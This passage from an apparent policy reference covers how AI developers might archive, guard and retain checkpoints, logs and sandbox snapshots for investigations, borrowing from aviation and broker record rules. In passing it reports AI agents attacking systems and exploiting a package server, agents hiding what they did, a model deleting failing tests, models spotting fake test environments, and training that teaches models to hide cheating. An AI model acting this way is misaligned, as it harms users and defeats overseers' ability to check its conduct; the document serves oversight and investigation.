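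RAND's level 5 requires that nobody be able to recover data once its key is lost. This is reasonable for one of many copies of a model in use, but dangerous for an archive, where the lost file may be the only evidence from a week of training. Splitting the key reduces the risk without creating a master key.

Splitting the key offers little protection if the developer secretly keeps a whole copy. A dedicated hardware device should therefore create and split the key without ever releasing it whole, with an outside witness present.

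#### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend it for critical records. It protects evidence from an intruder or a manager with something to hide. The developer can still erase personal data by destroying the record's encryption key.

Logs need similar protection while the system is running. At level 4, RAND suggests sending them to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. An agent that takes over the sending machine can still send false entries, but can't reach the earlier ones. The staff who run the agents shouldn't administer the receiving network, because an investigation may concern their decisions.

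Whenever someone opens the archive, a log should record who requested access, who approved it, which files they opened, and what material was taken out. Without this log, nobody could later rule out that someone had used an old checkpoint for another purpose.

### Who should hold the archive

The developer is the simplest choice to hold the archive. It already has the files, its engineers know how to restore them, and no extra copy has to leave its buildings. RAND's benchmarks also support this choice, since level 3 gives no third-party service access to the weights. But the developer also has the most to lose from an investigation. It could delete an embarrassing checkpoint or delay access to it, and the archive might disappear if the company went bankrupt.

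An independent escrow holder would keep the files for both the developer and future investigators, so the developer could not destroy the evidence alone. However, a holder that served several developers would be an exceptionally attractive target for attackers, so it would need security at least as good as the developers' own. No independent escrow service for the weights of leading models appears to exist yet.

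*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the closest proposal to a protected archive, called "model locking". Chips encrypt the weights during training, and a central or multinational body controls the decryption keys. Researchers could still train and test the model, but could not use it elsewhere without permission. The proposal is meant to control releases, but giving one party the files and another the keys would also suit an archive.

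Governments have legal powers and experience guarding secrets, and RAND expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. But governments also lose secrets, and RAND cites the theft of tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management. A government might also use the stored models for its own purposes, such as cyberattacks.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of holding identity records in China, and its conclusion also applies to snapshot archives. Splitting keys protects best against abuse, while state escrow concentrates power and is unsafe where courts can't restrain the authority in charge.

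Governments can also oversee an archive without holding it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect government-enforced security standards to achieve the most protection and compliance, at the highest cost to companies. Under such standards, inspectors could check the archive's inventory and locks without possessing any checkpoints. If the archive had to support an international agreement, other countries would also need to verify its security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

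Sharing custody among several holders avoids the worst weakness of each. The developer keeps the encrypted files, and an escrow holder keeps a second encrypted copy. Opening either copy requires three of five key parts, of which the developer has two and the escrow holder, an auditor and a regulator have one each. The developer therefore needs one outsider's consent, and the three outsiders can open the escrow copy together if the developer refuses or no longer exists. A thief who broke into the escrow holder would get only encrypted files and one of the three key parts needed to open them.

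This arrangement would slow down the developer's own investigations. The developer could keep recent checkpoints under its own control and seal them after a fixed period, but it could tamper with them undetected before then unless it had already published their hashes.

### How auditors can use an archive without receiving it

Auditors seldom need to take a checkpoint away. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a "clean team" examines a rival's secrets in a closed room and takes no part in business decisions that could benefit from them. Auditors would work on the developer's premises or on devices the developer monitors. METR's researchers worked on site in the Hugging Face case, but the terms let OpenAI remove non-public material from their report.

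The developer can let an auditor test an old model by restoring the checkpoint on isolated machines and running the tasks the auditor sends. The auditor receives the answers without getting access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch or influence the tests, since it could otherwise train later models to pass them.

The auditor also has to know that the restored model is the right one. Before the first test, the machine can compute the file's hash, and the auditor can compare it with the published register. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same principle to a funding agency's AI system. Auditors can confirm that the agency used the declared set-up without revealing to applicants how to game the scores.

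Auditors can each read a separate part of a transcript. *TRUST* (2026) proposes encrypting each step of a model's reasoning with its own key and giving each auditor access only to their assigned steps and the ones immediately before them. This protects secrets but could hide patterns, such as one agent assigning work to hundreds of others in the Hugging Face attack. At least one lead investigator should therefore be able to read everything.

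#### What each level of assurance requires

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. In the table, the uses of an archive are suggestions, and the other columns give Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | Possible use of the archive | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
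| AAL-1 | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system | Test a few restored checkpoints | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; interviews, internal documents and samples of logs | Repeat some of the developer's tests and read randomly chosen rollouts | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and records | Examine any checkpoint and request branch runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
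| AAL-4 | Continuous, assuming the company may be lying | Replay random segments and look for missing training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The later dates depend on investments that developers and auditors may not have made. Storing 244 full checkpoints in deep archive for five years costs $205,000, which is less than even the cheapest audit, so skilled auditors are likely to be the larger expense. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

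A company's internal auditors can do routine checks more cheaply. Gomez and colleagues point out that an in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm but is less independent. They favour an internal head of audit who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists, each with access only to what their task requires. Such a team could check the inventory every month, try to restore a random checkpoint and compare the access log with the approvals. These checks would find a missing key before an investigator needed it.

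### Running a model that is locked away

After an attack, the security team wants to lock the model away, because every run gives it another chance to cause harm and gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. But investigators want to run it, because that is the only way to answer some questions, such as whether the Hugging Face agents would have attacked if their task had been solvable.

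Many questions don't require running the model. The key holders should first ask whether transcripts, rollouts or a less dangerous checkpoint could answer the investigator's question. If not, they could allow tests in a sealed environment, which would work as follows:

1. The investigator names the checkpoint, the question, the people involved and an end date. Three key holders approve the request.
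2. Engineers copy the encrypted checkpoint to machines with no outside connection. Everything the agent needs, such as websites and a package server, is a local imitation with no real passwords.
3. The processors' trusted execution environment proves that it is running the approved software. Only then do the key holders release their parts, and the weights are readable only inside it.
4. The investigator loads encrypted tests, which the developer can't read.
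5. Results leave through a one-way link with a hardware limit, after two people have reviewed them.
6. Engineers preserve the logs, then wipe the machines. The encrypted original stays in the archive.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol for the third and fourth steps. The weights can stay secret while the surrounding software is public, so outsiders can check what the software does.

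A tight limit on outgoing data would still leave room for useful work. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total below 1% of the size of the weights, which is 20 GB for 2 TB of weights. RAND also advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less, which lowers the limit to 2 GB. This is enough text for about 25,000 rollouts, or 1,100 attempts at each of 22 checkpoints. Investigators could also analyse the rollouts inside and take out only the counts.

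Studying a model's internal calculations is harder to allow. RAND notes that many popular research tools need full access to the weights, which its level 3 interfaces forbid except in an isolated room from which nobody can remove electronic devices. An AAL-3 audit would probably have to take place in such a room.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole design on a leading model. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI ran a test with protected NVIDIA H100 processors, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 of them for its 16-bit weights alone, and the protection would have to cover the links between them. RAND warned in 2024 that the protected mode of graphics processors did not stop physical attacks, which matters if the developer under investigation owns the building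 that houses them.

Branch runs would be even harder to seal. Repeating one 9.8-hour interval on a tenth of the original processors would take about four days, even if the work divided perfectly. The different layout would also probably prevent an exact replay.

The model might also attack the sealed environment, which could contain a flaw like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in the package server. Results that people take out of the environment could include working attack code or text that misleads reviewers. Even if the environment is perfectly secure, the test could produce the wrong result if the model recognises that the websites are imitations.

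Developers could find many of these faults by rehearsing with a retired model whose weights are already public. An outside team would try to smuggle data out, and auditors would try to reproduce a known result. If the rehearsal failed, the developer would lose no secrets and could fix the environment before using it for a dangerous model.

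## What a retention and deletion rule should require

US regulators require airlines and stockbrokers to keep records that investigators may need. Airlines keep short recordings and must preserve them after an accident, while brokers must keep most records for a fixed number of years. A rule for AI developers can borrow from both systems, though neither was designed for records as dangerous as model checkpoints.

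### Flight recorders

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings, and a cockpit voice recorder, which continuously records over its oldest sound. The first voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and the US minimum later rose to two hours. The Federal Aviation Administration rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft.

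Two-hour cockpit recordings had often been too short. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and has since counted at least 14 more. It asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, more than seven years before the final rule.

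An accident changes how long an aircraft operator must keep a recording. *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the operator to keep the recordings for at least 60 days after a serious accident that ends the flight, or longer if the FAA or NTSB asks. *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, in the same regulations, also covers the wreckage, maintenance records and internal documents about the accident. The operator can't discard the documents until the NTSB allows it.

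Anyone who knowingly hides part of an aircraft after an accident can go to prison for up to ten years, according to FindLaw's *Aviation penalties*. Counsel Stack's *Penalties* lists a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day, before any adjustment for inflation, for breaking certain investigation rules.

### Brokers' records

Brokers must keep records whether or not anything goes wrong, under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that dates from 1948. The current text of Rule 17a-4, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep their main ledgers for six years and their business messages for three. They must keep founding documents and board minutes for as long as the firm exists. A firm that stops trading must still keep its other records until their periods end.

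The firm can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can erase or keep a time-stamped trail of every change so that it can recreate the original. Its system must automatically check that the records are complete, and the firm needs a backup. A senior manager or an independent third party also promises in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to.

The rule also covers reports that a firm can no longer reproduce. If a broker has changed its software and can't recreate an old report on unusual account activity, it must supply the settings that produced it. Similarly, an AI developer that has replaced its grader would need to keep the old grader's settings.

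Rule 17a-4 sets no penalties, but the SEC can impose large ones. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep messages about business that staff had sent on personal phones.

### Where the comparisons fail

A flight recorder can keep only the last 25 hours because people usually notice a plane crash at once. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 incident, so a recording that short would have been useless. Brokers keep records long enough, but regulators know in advance that they will want to see who bought what, whereas nobody knows which week of a training run will matter.

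Storing checkpoints also carries a risk that storing cockpit recordings doesn't, because a stolen checkpoint is a working model. AI has no specialised investigator like the NTSB, which can take custody of evidence and decide when a company may discard the rest.

### How much to keep

Investigators have the strongest reasons to want nearly everything kept. METR's proposal for root-cause investigations comes closest to this position, since outside researchers can't run a model or search training data that the developer has deleted. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases trying to hide what they had done. But as The Decoder describes it, the proposal concerns access and does not say how long companies should keep anything.

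Others want companies to keep much less, to protect privacy and business secrets or, in Haggstrom's case, to stop anyone stealing a dangerous model. This is a strong point, since nobody can steal or misuse a deleted file. But if a company deletes evidence, people harmed by an AI system may lose their case, and the company may benefit.

As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete agent logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. They would start with a longer period for risky uses, such as helping with financial decisions, buying things through a user's account or reading about weapons, but they don't specify a number of days. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention, but suggest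 that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse.

This approach works only if someone recognises the problem before the default period ends. Air Canada's managers didn't, and OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the agents' messages in June 2026. The default period therefore has to be longer than the usual delay before someone notices a problem.

### A proposed schedule

The schedule below is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or company has adopted it. Its default periods are judgements, except for the 30 days for customer content, which Anthropic already uses for its most capable models.

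| Material | Default period | What extends it | Who can open it | How the developer shows deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of every model released, used internally or allowed to act as an agent | Five years after last use | An incident, order or legal claim involving the model or its successors | Any three of five key holders | An outsider witnesses the destruction of the key |
| Intermediate weights, one set about every ten hours | One year after the last use of any model from the run | The same events, or a rollback during training | Any three of five key holders | An outsider witnesses the destruction of the key |
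| Optimizer state for those checkpoints | One year after release, or after the run if there is no release | An investigation that may need a branch run | Any three of five key holders | It has its own key, which the developer destroys |
| Rollouts, separate rewards, graders and environments | One year after the last use of any model from the run | An incident, or the discovery of a faulty grader | The incident team, and auditors on site | The developer destroys each item's key and keeps its hash |
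| Logs of agents' actions and of the servers they share | One year, or two for agents that can spend money, use credentials or reach the internet | An incident or an unexplained security alert | Security staff, the incident team and auditors | Destroyed keys, with a monthly count |
| Sandbox snapshots | Six months for security tests and agents with credentials; otherwise only changed files, kept with the log | An alert involving the sandbox or a shared server | Security staff, on isolated machines | Destroyed keys, with a monthly count |
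| Customer content | 30 days at the provider, or none if the customer stores it | Flagged misuse, for up to two years, or a legal duty | A few approved reviewers, or the customer | Destroyed keys, with a monthly count |

Developers should have to keep weights the longest, for five years, because an investigator can't retest a model that no longer exists. The EU's Code of Practice sets the same period for incident information, and California's SB 53 sets it for unredacted documents. The developer should be able to destroy a model earlier if an outside key holder agrees that it is too dangerous to store safely.

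Developers should keep intermediate weights and rollouts for at least as long as people use the model, because a fault can surface at any time during use. They should then keep them for another year, which allows for delays like Anthropic's seven-month one, with some margin. If a successor model may have inherited a faulty behavior, the developer should extend the period.

Developers can delete the optimizer state sooner because it is large, would be useful to a thief, and becomes less useful for exact replay as machines and software change. Without it, investigators could still do an approximate branch run from the weights. Its retention period is the least certain in the table because developers don't publish how long after release they start branch runs.

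Agent logs also need to last longer than seven months, and those of risky agents should be kept for a second year, following the reasoning of Ezell and colleagues. This row includes shared servers because OpenAI's agents left their messages on one. When an agent works for a customer, the longer period applies to records of the model version, tools, actions and times. The conversation counts as customer content and is normally deleted after 30 days, unless the law requires keeping it longer, as the EU's six-month rule for high-risk systems may.

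The rule should require keeping risky snapshots for six months. That is about twice the 90 days that passed in the Hugging Face case between the first known file on the package server and the alert. A shorter period would save no money in deep archive, because AWS charges for at least 180 days.

Ezell and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic had a two-year limit on keeping records of flagged misuse. Erasure requests still apply to all of this material, with the legal exceptions described earlier.

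### What should start a hold

A hold stops the deletion of everything connected with an event, including the encryption keys. The developer should start one when any of these things happens:

- an agent enters a system, inside or outside the company, without permission
- the company has a serious incident that it must report by law
- a model crosses a danger threshold in the company's safety framework
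- engineers abandon part of a training run because of how the model behaves
- a regulator, a court or someone with a credible claim asks for evidence.

Reaching a danger threshold belongs on the list even if nobody has been harmed, because investigators may want to know how the dangerous ability developed. The checkpoints from just before it appeared are especially valuable for this.

Anyone on duty should be able to put a hold on deletion without asking a manager. Pilots can do something similar by switching off the voice recorder after landing, before it overwrites the audio from the flight. An AI engineer only has to stop the deletion program, so training can continue.

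This first hold could last 60 days, the aviation minimum, while senior staff decide what it needs to cover. If OpenAI's responders had started one on 27 June 2026, it would have expired on 26 August, the day Wijk and colleagues published their report. OpenAI would have needed to extend it because questions about training were still open.

A hold must not stop staff from containing an attack. Under aviation rules, people may move wreckage to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage, but should photograph or sketch it first if possible. Similarly, responders who have no time to take a snapshot before wiping a machine should record what they destroyed and why.

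#### Who can release it

The company under investigation should not decide alone when to end a hold and resume deletion. If a regulator or court ordered the hold, only that body should end it. For other serious incidents, an outside key holder and the company's head of internal audit could decide together and give written reasons. The company could end a hold itself if the alert turned out to be false, but the register should show who decided.

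Someone should review each hold every six months, because it may cover personal data. The reviewer could release unrelated customer conversations from the hold early and keep the checkpoints and agent logs.

### Restore drills

A file can match its hash and still be useless because nobody has the key, the software or a machine that can load it. Automatic checks, like those the SEC requires, can find damaged files. The developer also needs restore drills, which would work as follows:

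1. An auditor picks a checkpoint at random, and the developer records how long it takes to produce it.
2. Engineers load it on different machines from those used in training.
3. They run a fixed set of inputs and compare the outputs with those saved when the checkpoint entered the archive.
4. Once a year, they also resume training from a full checkpoint for a few hundred steps and compare the result with a saved reference.
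5. If anything fails, they repair it from the second copy and test other checkpoints from the same period.

If 12 of the 244 checkpoints no longer load, testing a different checkpoint each month gives a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 12 within a year. Testing ten each quarter raises the chance to 89%, and retrieving all 40 costs about $1,400 at AWS's slower retrieval speed.

A successful drill also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The developer should repeat the drill after changing its encryption or retiring a type of processor, even if the last drill was only a month ago.

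### A register that reveals missing items

The developer should give every item a number in a register before writing the file, so that a missing file leaves a visible gap. The register would also list each item's hash, location, planned deletion date and any hold on deletion. The example shows four checkpoints from one run.

| Number | File in the archive? | Entry in the register | What an auditor should conclude |
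|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Yes | Due for deletion in 2029 | Nothing is wrong |
| 97 | No | Deleted on schedule on 3 March, before any hold | The deletion followed the rule |
| 98 | Yes | On hold since 10 March | The developer must not delete it |
| 99 | No | Due for deletion in 2029 | The file is missing, and the developer must explain why |

The developer should publish a hash of the register every week, so that it can't remove an entry after an incident without being noticed. The register takes up very little space, so the developer should keep it for as long as the company or its successor exists, as brokers do with their founding documents.

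Auditors should check for training runs that nobody entered in the register by comparing it with records from the system that assigns processors to jobs, and with electricity or cloud bills. If 10,000 processors ran for a month and nothing in the register explains it, an entry is missing.

Deletion is harder to prove than retention. After the developer destroys an encryption key, an auditor can confirm that the known copies no longer open, but the search for stray copies has to continue.

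### A large developer and a small one

Suppose the developer in the earlier examples releases its trillion-parameter model as soon as the 100-day run ends, and customers use it for two years. At deep-archive prices, storing the 244 full checkpoints for the first year costs about $41,000, and storing only their weights for the next two years costs about $12,000. Rollouts, changed sandbox files, pretraining text and 100,000 sandbox snapshots bring the total to about $60,000. A guarded site and the staff to run it would cost far more.

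If staff discover two months after release that the model deletes failing tests, they can find when the behaviour began and do a branch run. If they discover it after 14 months, they still have the weights and rollouts but can do only an approximate branch run. If someone discovers it two years after the model is retired, only the final weights remain, so investigators could confirm the behaviour but probably not trace its origin.

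Suppose a company of 12 people fine-tunes a public model with 8 billion parameters and sells it as a booking agent. Twenty full checkpoints take up 2.2 TB and cost about $27 a year to store. Logs for a million sessions of 1 MB each would cost about $12 a year. The company can afford the storage, but it could hardly afford outside key holders and ten restore drills a quarter.

Aviation rules account for aircraft size partly by giving smaller aircraft more time to comply. The 25-hour voice recorder requirement applies to airliners with 30 or more seats built since May 2025, but to aircraft under about 27 tonnes only if they are built from February 2029. Some small aircraft don't need a voice recorder. All brokers follow the same rule, but the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) notes that larger and more complex businesses have more records.

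A rule could base requirements for training records on the size of the training run, and requirements for agent logs on the agent's risk. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would follow the whole schedule. Smaller developers would keep the weights of the models they use and the logs of risky agents, and would do one restore drill a year. A company that rents its model from a provider would keep the exact version name and request numbers, and the provider would keep the weights.

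Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so if a small developer's model causes a serious incident or crosses a danger threshold, the full retention schedule should apply to that model from then on.

### The main objections

#### Cost

Storing records is cheap compared with training, but searching them later can be expensive, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation. Developers would pay for searches only when something needed investigating, and a good index would reduce the cost.

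Applying the rule to new training runs first would also limit the cost. The FAA estimated that equipping future aircraft with recorders that keep longer recordings would add about $151 million over 20 years before discounting, while replacing the recorders in existing aircraft would cost about $582 million. An AI developer often can't comply for old runs because it has already deleted the checkpoints.

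#### Trade secrets

Keeping a record doesn't require publishing it. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in incident reports and save the complete ones for investigators.

The risk is greater in a lawsuit, where the other side may be a competitor. Under US law, according to govinfo, a judge must review a cockpit recording in private before deciding whether a party can have the parts that the NTSB has not released. Courts could treat checkpoints and graders the same way, and let a neutral expert run the tests where possible.

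#### Staff may write less down

Pilots raised the same objection to longer recordings. Some individuals and the Teamsters union told the FAA that crews would censor themselves for fear of being misunderstood or punished. The FAA replied that it can't use voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but admitted that it can't control what employers do with them. It gave no evidence in its reply on whether crews would speak less freely.

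Machines create most of the records in an AI archive, so staff can't prevent them by staying silent. Staff could still move sensitive discussions to private phones, as staff at J.P. Morgan did. A rule could reduce the temptation by barring companies from using the archive to punish honest mistakes, while still punishing anyone who destroys or falsifies records.

Developers should also keep records made for investigations out of any training that penalises suspicious reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the behaviour. If a developer used stored transcripts for such training, later transcripts could look cleaner even though the model's conduct had not changed.

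#### Compliance on paper

A company could have a retention policy, a register and a named manager, and still be unable to produce a working checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise. Unannounced restore drills make that less likely, particularly if the company has to publish how many it failed. Fines also need to be large enough to matter, since $1,000 a day would mean little to a company that spends $100 million on a training run.

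A retention rule can fail even when everyone follows it, if the required period is too short. Airlines could follow the two-hour rule for cockpit voice recorders exactly and still lose recordings that investigators needed. Investigators should report every case in which a record they needed no longer existed, including its age and type, and regulators should use those reports to revise the retention schedule every two years.
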